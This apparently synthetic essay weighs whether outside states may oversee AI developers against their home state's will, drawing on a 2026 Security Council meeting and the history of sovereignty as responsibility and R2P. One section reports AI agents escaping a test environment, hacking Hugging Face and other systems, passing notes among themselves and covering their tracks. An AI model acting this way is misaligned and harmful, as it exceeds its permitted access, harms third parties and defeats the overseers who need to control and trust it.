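# Whether international oversight of AI developers can be legitimate when their home state objects

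## What is being overseen, and what the home state objects to

The frontier developers are the few companies, mostly American and Chinese, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a home state, where it has its headquarters and whose law governs it most directly, but people use its models almost everywhere, and the effects of its accidents can cross borders too. An affected state is one whose people or systems are harmed, or put at risk, by a developer in another country. External oversight is any check on a developer by a body outside its home state, from a request for information to an order to stop. If the home state agrees to the check, the remaining problems are mostly cost, secrecy and expertise. If it refuses, the states that want the check need some right to proceed anyway, and governments disagree about whether they have one.

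### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

That disagreement became public at the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial meeting on AI for 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

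The heads of two frontier developers asked the ministers for more international mechanisms, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests, a notification system, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments. As Xinhua reported them, neither man's proposals included a power to stop a company.

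Answering for the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the American government rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". (President Trump had adopted "superintelligence" as a name for all AI the day before.) Kratsios said that sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people would secure a prosperous future, and that a "global regulator" would not. In the remark that matters most for other governments, quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said that Americans' own representatives would legislate for Americans and added, "You should do the same for your people."

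The speech raises several objections that can be judged separately. One concerns knowledge. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, quotes the line "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". Better evaluators could meet that objection, and Amodei's proposals would help to train them. Another concerns pace. Anews reported Kratsios as saying that rapid progress is no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. Other governments can weigh the benefits and dangers differently, and his argument contains no reason why their judgement should count for less.

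The objection from authority is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the inspectors were expert and the inspection harmless. Americans choose the people who make rules for American companies, but nobody chose a global regulator. Yet if each government regulates for its own people, Kenya or Norway may set terms for any American model on its own territory, which the American delegation may not have wanted. The principle fails when harm starts on a server in one country and reaches a server in another, because the affected state's law, applied at home, does not reach the cause.

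Kratsios had taken the same line a year earlier, in September 2025, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The position therefore predates the incidents of 2026 and did not change after them. The dispute is over who oversees AI rather than whether anyone should. Kratsios listed American work with frontier developers on testing new capabilities, and Trump promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, saw a different threat to sovereignty. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the 2025 debate, Bengio warns states not to cede their sovereignty "to companies or the models they deploy".

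### What the developers' systems did

The incidents that led to the meeting involved agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers and networks by themselves. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and software. They left notes for one another and tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. That month Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Meta reported a similar case, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June.

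In the July cases the developers were still testing their models. Deployment therefore has to cover any use of a model, including use inside the company, as well as public release or sale. A foreign regulator that controlled only sales could not have regulated those tests. Requiring developers to test before release would not solve the problem alone, because here the testing was the dangerous activity, and an overseer would have needed to know how well the developer had sealed the test environment. The cases also differ in whom they harmed. Hugging Face is an American company, so the damage there fell within the home state, while Australia was an affected state in the full sense.

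### The call for control and the governments outside it

Two days before the Council met, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries was 21 by the time the Dutch government published the statement on 22 September. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

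The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

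The statement is weaker than the word "control" in the title suggests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it is not binding, founds no agency and fixes no thresholds. The leaders call for mandatory testing but leave open who would mandate it, so a home state could satisfy that part with its own law. The call is therefore closer to the American position on testing than the speeches made it sound, but the two are far apart on verification, because a home state cannot provide an outside check on itself.

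The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the list in September, but not all of them opposed international rules. France ran the Council meeting and urged states to write common rules within the UN, and Britain's prime minister wanted to broker a global agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20. On 9 November both governments, with Japan, signed a different text. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. The declaration places safety standards under the oversight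 of "competent national authorities", with independent evaluation by third parties. It does not create a joint mechanism for sharing incident reports, and only recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government protective of its sovereignty could accept that wording, but the United States did not sign. Its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the talks, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

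China supports global governance of AI but also defends state sovereignty, so its position is not the opposite of the American one. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council on 23 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries need a stronger voice there. Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai at China's initiative. But in the same speech, published by Xinhua in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu insisted on each state's right to choose its own AI technology and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Two months later, in another Council debate, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*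 (2026). Fu did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese developers in either speech, as Xinhua reported them, and a government can refuse such inspections while still wanting a global framework.

Russia's delegate was more direct. In the summary given by Xinhua's report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia held that states should decide on controls at national level, and that any dialogue should rest on consensus and stay between governments. Three of the Security Council's five permanent members put sovereignty near the centre of their case, for rather different reasons.

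### Sovereignty, consent and the reach of a state's law

Sovereignty is a state's authority to govern its own territory and people without answering to a superior. A sovereign state can bind itself by joining a treaty, but a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't joined. So if the 21 countries founded their institution and gave it inspectors, the United States would have no obligations to it. An outside check is normally an intrusion unless the state has consented to it.

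The rule of non-intervention protects that arrangement by forbidding states to coerce one another in matters that are for each state to decide. Both conditions matter for AI. Pressure alone is not coercion, so criticizing a state or asking it questions does not break the rule. It is also debatable whether the safety of a frontier model is a matter for the home state alone once the model's agents have been found on other countries' computers.

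The same doubt explains why governments argued over whether AI belonged in the Security Council. The UN Charter forbids the organisation to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement measures that the Council takes against threats to peace. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Before the meeting, an anonymous European diplomat told Reuters that loss of control was "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times). If that is right, the objection that AI is a domestic matter is much weaker in the Council. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any measure against themselves.

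International law also separates making rules from enforcing them. A state may often make rules about conduct abroad that does damage at home, but it may not enforce them in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. Singapore could make it a crime to let an AI agent break into Singaporean computers, wherever the operator is, but its police could not search the operator's servers in California without American permission. Singapore could fine the operator's local branch, if it has one.

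Legality means conformity with law. Legitimacy is the right to act or to rule, which may or may not match what the law allows. A home state that turns inspectors away breaks no treaty if it never signed one, but people abroad whom its developers have harmed may still have a just complaint against it. Similarly, if 21 governments lawfully founded an institution among themselves, Americans, who have no vote in it, could still fairly question its right to direct American companies. Altman told the Council that "governments accountable to the people they serve" should shape the most important decisions about AI. Both camps could agree with that, since it doesn't specify which governments or which people.

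### A ladder of external oversight

"Oversight" covers acts ranging from sending a letter to dropping a bomb, and an argument that justifies one may not justify another. The table lists these acts from mildest to harshest, with what each would need to overcome the home state's refusal.

| Rung | What the outside state or body does | What would justify it over a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Asks the developer or home state for test results, incident reports or safety plans | Does anyone owe an answer, and to whom? |
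| Condition on market access | Admits a model to its own market only on stated terms | Do the terms fit the risk to local people, or are they a lever on the home state's policy? |
| Remote testing | Has evaluators probe the model over a network, from outside the home state | If the developer is willing and the home state is not, whose refusal counts? |
| On-site inspection | Sends people into offices and data centres to read logs, question staff and check safeguards | What could stand in for the home state's consent to foreign officials on its soil? |
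| Order to halt a deployment | Tells the developer to stop a release, a sale or internal use, beyond the issuer's own territory | Where does the authority over the company come from, and how certain must the danger be? |
| Sanctions | Puts costs on the developer or home state, such as frozen assets or trade bans | Is there a wrong to answer, and may people with no part in it bear the cost? |
| Sabotage or force | Disables models, computers or buildings, secretly or openly | Could a danger from AI meet the law's conditions for force, and would the act reduce it? |

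The acts are ranked by how heavily they bear on the home state, not by how likely they are to be unlawful. A government may close its market to a model and cost the developer a great deal of money without breaking any law, whereas even one official who searches a data centre without the home state's permission breaks the law. If Singapore orders a developer to stop selling in Singapore, the order is a condition on market access. An order to halt ranks as harsher only when it is meant to bind the developer at home or worldwide.

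Most of what governments and companies proposed in 2026 sits low on the ladder. Incident reporting is a request for information, and so is the proposal from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that developers should have to share the full record of what an agent did. Even the United States and China, the two leading home states, have considered some reporting to each other. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, published by Arab News, reports that their officials discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September. Independent evaluation could mean remote testing or on-site inspection, depending on the access. Amodei has suggested giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, which might well involve both. The signatories of the September call proposed no sanctions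 and no power to halt a model.

Some critics think the search for a new institution distracts from powers that governments already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government could hold developers to account now, under European legislation and existing laws against hacking. The EU can act through its control of market access, without Washington's consent. Action by the American government would be home-state enforcement, which a foreign government can urge but not carry out.

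It also matters whether the state or the company is refusing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, although the US government did not. They promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate, and to keep the means to shut down their own models. Remote testing can therefore go ahead at a company's invitation, even if the White House objects to global governance, unless American law forbids it. But only the United States can allow foreign officials to exercise public authority on American soil. A company can also withdraw its invitation, and Google and Meta did not sign the declaration.

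## How sovereignty came to be seen as conditional

A home state that turns inspectors away relies on the rule of non-intervention. Since the 1990s, some diplomats and scholars have argued that a state's claim to be left alone depends on its protecting the people it governs, a doctrine called sovereignty as responsibility. UN members adopted a narrow form of it in 2005 as the responsibility to protect, or R2P. Sovereignty as responsibility began as a response to the displacement of people within their own countries and was not designed for software companies.

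### Francis Deng and the displaced

People who flee violence across a border can claim protection as refugees, but those who flee within their own country remain under the authority of a government that failed to prevent the violence and may have caused it. In the early 1990s there were about 24 million of these internally displaced people and 17 million refugees, according to figures cited by Deng (1993) in a study for the UN Commission on Human Rights. Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat and legal anthropologist, had become the Secretary-General's representative for the displaced in 1992. He visited five countries, including El Salvador and Somalia, and sent a questionnaire to every government, of which sixteen had answered by mid-December. Because the displaced fell under domestic jurisdiction, no international body had a special duty to protect them, and any help they got was improvised.

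Some governments kept relief agencies away from starving people and cited sovereignty as the reason. In his *Opening remarks* to a conference in Trondheim, Deng replied that sovereignty had never meant that. He said it gives a state control of its territory and people so that it can establish law and order there. On this view, sovereignty has a purpose, and a government can't use it to defend conduct that defeats that purpose.

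*Sovereignty as Responsibility* (Deng, Kimaro and colleagues, 1996), a book from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, set out the full theory. It argues that sovereignty no longer shields a state from interference. Sovereignty is instead "a charge of responsibility", for which the state answers to its own people and to outsiders. Deng and his colleagues judged African governments by how well they managed conflict, the economy and social welfare. They concluded that South Africa in the 1990s and Ghana since 1980 had improved impressively, while Rwanda, Somalia, Liberia, Nigeria and Sudan had failed.

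Deng argued that states should answer to outsiders because responsibility implies accountability, and displaced people, whom their governments exclude and often persecute, have little or no capacity to enforce it. In his view, only the international community has the leverage to do so. *African Reckoning* (Deng and Lyons, 1998) extended the argument to oppressed people in general.

That argument applies unevenly to the home states of AI developers. Americans can vote out a government that neglects AI safety, so they have less need of foreigners to hold it to account, which is roughly what Kratsios told the Security Council. Chinese citizens don't have that option. An Australian whose data an American agent steals can't vote in American elections either and so, like Deng's displaced people, lacks leverage over the government in question. But Deng's theory is based on a state's duties to the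 people it governs, and the United States doesn't govern Australians.

Many governments suspected that the theory was a pretext for intrusion. According to Forced Migration Review, part of Deng's task was to reassure them while persuading them that sovereignty carried a duty to protect and assist. He argued that a state which met its basic obligations would have little to fear from outsiders. Erin Mooney, quoted in Mares (2024), *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, recalled that Deng began virtually every meeting with a government by setting out his view of sovereignty, and only then raised his concerns about that country.

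### The African origins of the idea

Most histories of the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) start with the wars of the 1990s and with Western governments. The University of Pretoria's *Francis Deng shaping global human security norms* argues that these histories have often erased Deng, the African who originated the concept. Mares, a political theorist at Princeton, has made a fuller case for its African origins.

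Deng comes from Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan, where his father was a chief whose authority the British had strengthened. By 1972, two decades before his UN work, he was writing about displaced Southern Sudanese. British administrators had ruled through chiefs and treated each tribe as a closed, traditional unit. They did little to prepare the south for government, and when Sudanese officials took over, southerners got four junior posts out of 800. On Mares's reading, Deng thought strict sovereignty repeated the colonial mistake by treating each new state as a closed community whose internal violence concerned nobody else. He mainly wanted to build states that could settle conflicts through politics. He gave much less attention to armed intervention and did not want outsiders to change regimes.

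Other Africans were also coming to see sovereignty as conditional. The Kampala Document, which the African Leadership Forum promoted, tied the continent's security to the responsible exercise of sovereignty. The Organisation of African Unity had made non-intervention a founding principle, but its successor, the African Union, wrote an exception into its founding treaty in 2000. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its Assembly decides to. Individual members still may not interfere in one another's affairs.

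Mares anticipates the objection that an idea's origin does not settle how powerful states will use it. That objection seems right, but the history refutes the claim that the idea was simply a Western invention. Unlike R2P, the African treaty lets the Union act over a government's protest on the basis of consent that the state gave when it joined. This difference matters for AI because neither the United States nor China has given any such consent there.

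### The commission of 2001

The Security Council did not stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly how it would respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada answered by setting up the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, led by Gareth Evans of Australia and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission's unanimous report, gave the doctrine its name.

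The commissioners wanted to stop talking about a "right to intervene" because they thought the phrase put the claims of the interveners ahead of the needs of people in danger, neglected prevention and recovery, and made anyone with doubts look inhumane. They proposed that each state has the first responsibility to protect its people. If a population is suffering serious harm through war, repression or state failure, and its state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, non-intervention "yields" to an international responsibility. The state remains sovereign, but its protection against interference depends on its conduct. Even after an invasion, the commissioners wrote, the state would keep its legal title, and only its exercise of sovereignty would be suspended.

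The 2001 report *The Responsibility to Protect* divided the international responsibility into duties to prevent, react and rebuild, and called prevention the most important. Prevention can include aid, mediation, fact-finding missions, human rights monitors and, if a government resists, the threat of sanctions. Reaction may mean sanctions, international prosecution or, in extreme cases, war. Rebuilding means restoring security, courts and an economy, and then handing them back to local people. The report said outsiders should consider less intrusive measures first at each stage.

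The report's criteria apply only to military intervention. The commissioners said the threshold could be lower for political, economic and judicial measures, but not by how much. Anyone who uses the criteria to judge an inspection is therefore applying a test designed for a much more severe intrusion.

#### Just cause

The commission accepted two grounds for military intervention. One is large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended", with or without genocidal intent, caused by a state's deliberate action, neglect, inability to act or collapse. The other is large-scale ethnic cleansing, actual or apprehended, by killing, expulsion, terror or rape. "Apprehended" allows action before the killing starts, on clear evidence that it is likely. The commissioners refused to put a number on "large scale". They excluded racial discrimination, the jailing of opponents and military coups as grounds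 for intervention, though sanctions might be a proper response to those.

The first cause is broad enough to include overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes in which many people are dying, or may die, and the state will not or cannot cope or call for help. It makes no moral distinction between killing by the state and killing by others whom the state fails to stop. Its wording would cover a case in which a home state negligently let a company release a model that helped someone start a lethal epidemic among the state's own people. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and would fall far short of this threshold.

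The commissioners also faced a problem of proof, because they could think of no institution that would settle the facts beyond dispute. Several people they consulted suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross, but it would not take on a role so close to political decisions. The commissioners relied instead on reports by UN agencies, independent organisations and journalists, and on special missions that the Council or the Secretary-General could send. Survivors of a massacre can report it abroad, but the evidence that an AI model is dangerous is mostly on the developer's own computers. Other states may therefore be unable to show that the threshold has been reached without the access they are asking for.

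#### The other five criteria

Four further tests are meant to make intervention cautious. Right intention requires that the main purpose be to halt or avert suffering. The commissioners accepted that motives would be mixed, but they preferred joint operations supported by the region and the people in danger. Last resort requires reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would fail, though interveners need not try them all first. The means must be proportional, limited to the minimum scale, duration and intensity needed to protect the population. Finally, intervention must have reasonable prospects of success and must not be likely to produce worse results than doing nothing.

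The commissioners accepted that the last test would in practice rule out force against any permanent member of the Security Council or other major power, because a great war would probably follow. They answered the charge of double standards by saying that if states cannot intervene everywhere they should, that is no reason to intervene nowhere. Sanctions and other pressure would remain possible against a great power. Even this comparatively permissive version of the doctrine therefore gives no support to using force, the most coercive form of external oversight, against the United States or China.

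The sixth criterion is right authority. The commissioners said that any state wanting to intervene should first ask the Security Council for authorisation, and that the permanent members should agree not to veto a humanitarian intervention with majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council refused or delayed, the General Assembly could consider the matter in an emergency session, where a two-thirds vote would carry great moral weight but would not be binding. Regional organisations could act within their own areas and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners also warned that if the Council failed to act in a case that shocked the conscience, concerned states "may not rule out other means", but they did not say that those means would be lawful.

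### What governments accepted in 2005

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, at first flatly rejected the proposal, according to Mares, who draws on the scholar Alex Bellamy. India and Malaysia were particularly worried, and John Bolton, the American ambassador to the UN, was a fierce critic. Deng helped to persuade doubtful governments of the Global South. At the 2005 World Summit, negotiators held back the final draft so that nobody could reopen it. The UN General Assembly adopted the *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) without a vote on 16 September. R2P fills only three paragraphs of the 38-page document, and governments that disliked them would have had to reject the whole text, so the consensus was real but probably shallower than it looks.

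In paragraph 138 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome, every state accepts a responsibility to protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and to prevent these crimes and incitement to them. Other states should encourage and help it to do so. Under paragraph 139, the international community, working through the UN, has a responsibility to use peaceful means to help protect populations from those crimes. Governments also declare themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their people.

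| Question | The commission, 2001 | UN members, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including some natural and environmental disasters | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| What must be true of the state? | It is unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is itself the perpetrator | It is manifestly failing to protect them |
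| Who may authorise force? | The Security Council, with the General Assembly and regional bodies as fallbacks | The Security Council, case by case |
| Must other states act? | They have a fallback responsibility | They have a responsibility to use peaceful means, and are "prepared" to do more |
| What else limits force? | Right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | Peaceful means must be inadequate, and the UN Charter applies |
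| What happens afterwards? | A duty to rebuild | No duty to rebuild, only general help to states in building capacity |

"Manifestly failing" replaced "unwilling or unable". The older phrase requires a judgement about a government's motives and capacities, while the newer one concerns results that outsiders can see. This makes some cases easier to establish because nobody has to prove bad faith, and others harder because the failure has to be plain. A government that funds safety tests and prosecutes offenders is not manifestly failing just because foreign experts think its rules are too weak. It is less clear whether a government can be manifestly failing before anyone has died, though paragraph 138 includes prevention in the duty, which suggests that it can.

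The final text was more restrictive than the commission's, but governments had committed themselves to it. New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the result a licence to protect more people combined with a "procedural leash". Some scholars regard it as a messy compromise that removed the doctrine's coercive core. Mares thinks it came closer to Deng's original view, which emphasised helping states to protect their own people. Either reading is plausible, because the paragraphs stress assistance but also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the Council may authorise force.

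Paragraph 139 changed the law rather little. During the 1990s, the Council had authorised coercive action over crises inside single countries by finding that they threatened international peace, and it can still do so without mentioning R2P. France relied on this older power when it argued in 2026 that AI belonged on the Council's agenda. Using the power requires no finding that a government has failed its own people.

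### The three pillars of 2009

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon arranged the 2005 commitments into three pillars in the United Nations report *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009). The first is each state's duty to protect its population from the four crimes. The second is other states' commitment to help it do so, through training, mediation or support for its institutions. The third is a timely and decisive collective response, peaceful or coercive, when a state is manifestly failing to protect its population. Ban insisted that the pillars had no fixed order and that outsiders need not wait for assistance to fail before preparing a response.

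Two details in the report bear on AI. The duty under the first pillar covers everyone in the state's population, "whether nationals or not", so the United States' duty extends to a Kenyan engineer living in San Francisco but not to a Kenyan in Nairobi. Ban also refused to add new dangers to the list, writing that extending R2P to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the consensus of 2005 and stretch the concept beyond recognition. (Governments had quarrelled over whether R2P applied to natural disasters after a cyclone struck Burma in 2008.) An accident with an AI model is a similar kind of disaster, so R2P would not cover it. R2P could apply if someone used a model to commit genocide or another of the four crimes, but mainly because of the crime, not the technology.

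Governments mostly liked this restraint. *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2009), by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, reports that all but a handful of speakers at a General Assembly debate in July 2009 agreed that the 2005 text was not open for renegotiation, and that at least two-thirds of the statements praised Ban's report. Egypt spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which had once rejected R2P. It reaffirmed the idea but warned of abuse, a fear that many governments thought justified after the 2011 intervention in Libya. Cuba, Venezuela and Iran denied that the 2005 paragraphs had created a doctrine. A proposal to widen R2P to cover AI would therefore meet opposition from R2P's supporters as well as its opponents.

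### The doctrine as an argument

No single text contains the whole argument. Its starting point comes from Deng, its cautionary conditions mainly from the commission, and its limits from those governments set in 2005. The combined argument follows, with a note on the scope of each premise.

1. A state holds authority over its territory so that it can protect the population there, and its claim to be left alone depends on its doing so. *Own people only. Harm abroad would need a different ground.*
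2. It must protect that population from a defined class of grave harms, which since 2005 has meant the four crimes. *Own people only. The list would have to grow to include an AI accident, wherever the victims live.*
3. If the state is manifestly failing to do this, responsibility passes to other states acting together. *Own people only. For private companies, "failing" must include failing to control them.*
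4. While the failure lasts, non-intervention does not forbid measures to protect the population, provided that milder means are inadequate and the measures are likely to do more good than harm. *Own people only. Harm abroad would require a new account of who is protecting whom.*
5. Any coercive measure needs the Security Council's authorisation. *The same for victims at home or abroad, and for states or companies.*
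6. This state is manifestly failing, and the Council has authorised this measure. *A question of fact in each case.*

Conclusion: other states may carry out the measure even though the state objects.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a home state that rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. It could accept the first five and deny that it is failing, or it could reject the first and hold that a people's right to govern itself does not depend on how well its government performs.

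The first premise is the hardest to extend abroad. A state owes protection to the people it governs because it has power over them and claims their obedience. It claims no obedience from foreigners, so whatever it owes them must have another source. The commission described one when it wrote that sovereignty implies a dual responsibility, to respect the basic rights of people inside the state and to respect the sovereignty of other states. A government that expects others to stay out of its affairs must stay out of theirs in return. This argument works well against a government that sends its own agents into foreign computers. But a government that merely fails to stop a company from doing the same has not clearly violated this obligation, unless it also has a duty to control what private parties do from its territory.

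In one paragraph of their report, the commissioners extend the fallback responsibility to cases where people outside a state "are directly threatened by actions taking place there". Philip Cunliffe, a critic of the doctrine, also describes it as making each state responsible to the society of states for keeping suffering within its borders from spilling over into threats to peace. But the commissioners did not design their criteria for such cases. Writing just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they called protecting people in another state "fundamentally different" from responding to an attack on a state's own people, for which the UN Charter already provides a right of self-defence.

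The difference affects the fourth premise as well. Under R2P, outsiders intervene to help other people, and the test of right intention guards against states presenting self-interest as rescue. An affected state that demands to inspect a foreign developer is protecting itself. Its motive is easier to believe, and it has its own grievance, but it would also be judging its own case.

Applying the doctrine to private companies requires fewer changes, provided that the duty stays with the state. The commissioners already counted harm by non-state actors that a government neglects or cannot stop, and the 2005 text asks governments to protect their people from the four crimes without specifying who might commit them. Neither document gives companies duties of their own. *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, a later paper by Deng and Maiwen Ngalueth, moves some way in that direction.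 It proposes to judge every institution by how well it protects the people it serves, and to give each one responsibilities in proportion to its authority. The paper was written with places such as Abyei in mind, where rival administrations, peacekeepers and customary chiefs share power, and its list of institutions includes no companies. An AI developer with millions of users has influence over them but doesn't govern them. Extending the proposal to developers would become more plausible if governments ceded sovereignty to them, which Yoshua Bengio warned against in 2025.

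The fifth premise applies to AI as worded, and it is the one most likely to stop the argument in practice, because the leading home states can veto the authorisation. The commission's proposed restraint on the veto would not help much. It exempted matters involving a permanent member's vital interests, and the United States and China would surely say that frontier AI involves theirs.

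## Critics of the doctrine and the replies to them

The United States and China could veto Security Council action against them, and many critics see that exemption as the main fault of sovereignty as responsibility. They say the doctrine makes the independence of weak states conditional while strong states keep theirs whatever they do. Others would object even if powerful governments applied the doctrine evenly, because it makes a government answer to foreigners for how it treats its own citizens. These critics were mostly writing about wars and sanctions. A government that wants to keep inspectors out of its AI companies could use many of their arguments, though some would weaken its own case.

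### One rule for the weak

After Kofi Annan pressed the General Assembly in 1999 to accept intervention against mass killing, Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, asked whether the new norm would apply "only in weak or weakened states" or in all states. An article in Global Policy Forum's archive reports that he thought the first far more likely and insisted that intervention required the consent of the state concerned. Mohammed Ayoob, an Indian-born political scientist, warned in 2002 that conditional sovereignty could again divide the world into civilized and uncivilized states.

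Mahmood Mamdani developed the charge in more detail in *The New Humanitarian Order*, after the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court sought an arrest warrant for Sudan's president in 2008. In his account, sovereignty still holds in large parts of the world, but outsiders suspend it for states they define as "failed" or "rogue", most of them in Africa and the Middle East. He argues that people in those states also lose the political rights of citizens, including a share in collective self-determination, and become what he calls wards, who have a claim to survival under international protection and little else.

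Mamdani compares this arrangement with the League of Nations, which let the victors of the First World War govern former colonies as guardians. Belgium, the guardian of Rwanda, hardened Hutu and Tutsi into racial categories and wrote discrimination into law. Mamdani argues that the other colonial powers did not hold Belgium to account because that would have exposed their own record. He saw the same reluctance in the International Criminal Court. The United States refused to join it, and by mid-2003 had signed agreements with 37 countries not to hand over each other's nationals to the court. The court's first four investigations were all in African countries, and Washington had no major objection to any of them.

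This complaint is about who applies the doctrine, so the doctrine's African origins do not answer it. Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the 2001 commission, and other defenders usually reply that doing some good is better than doing none. A 2011 Project Syndicate column makes this argument, holding that Libya and Côte d'Ivoire met five tests for military intervention while Bahrain, Syria and Yemen did not, partly because outsiders still had other options there. This defence works if the same tests lead to different answers in different cases, but not if governments apply them only to their enemies. Looking at how governments treat their friends would show whether they do.

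Moses (2024), in *Gaza and the Political and Moral Failure of the Responsibility to Protect*, compares how advocates of the responsibility to protect (R2P) responded to Libya and to Gaza. In early 2011 the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine's main advocacy group, publicly demanded sanctions and a no-fly zone against Libya. Israel's assault on Gaza killed an estimated 20,000 Palestinians, more than 8,000 of them children, within about three months of the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Global Centre called for a ceasefire, but Moses found no R2P group asking for sanctions or a no-fly zone. Western governments continued to give Israel military support.

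Moses aims much of his criticism at Alex Bellamy, a scholar based in Australia and one of the doctrine's best-known defenders. Bellamy blamed the doctrine's troubles largely on authoritarian governments, which fear what it might allow, and in 2021 he wrote of a "massive gap" between liberal democracy and government by atrocity. Moses replies that democracies also commit and support atrocities when it suits their interests. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect has since written that it and others spent two years calling for R2P in Gaza. This partly rebuts the charge against the advocates, but not the more serious charge against the governments with the power to act.

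### Answering to outsiders

David Chandler, a British political theorist, objects that sovereignty as responsibility moves the burden of justification. The UN Charter requires a state that wants to intervene to explain itself, but Chandler argues in *Imposing the 'Liberal Peace'* (2004) that the doctrine makes the state facing intervention show that it deserves to be left alone. The 2001 commission's background volume made states accountable to their own populations and to "the community of responsible states". Chandler thinks a power that answers to an outside body isn't sovereign.

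Chandler also distrusts the milder measures that the commissioners hoped would reassure people. They placed prevention and coercion on a continuum, and prevention could extend to a country's constitution, economy, courts and army. Many non-Western governments had asked for development aid so they could deal with their problems themselves. In Chandler's view, they got outside supervision instead, backed by the threat of force if they did not cooperate. An American official could similarly argue that a request for AI incident reports looks harmless, but that refusing it would become evidence for stronger measures.

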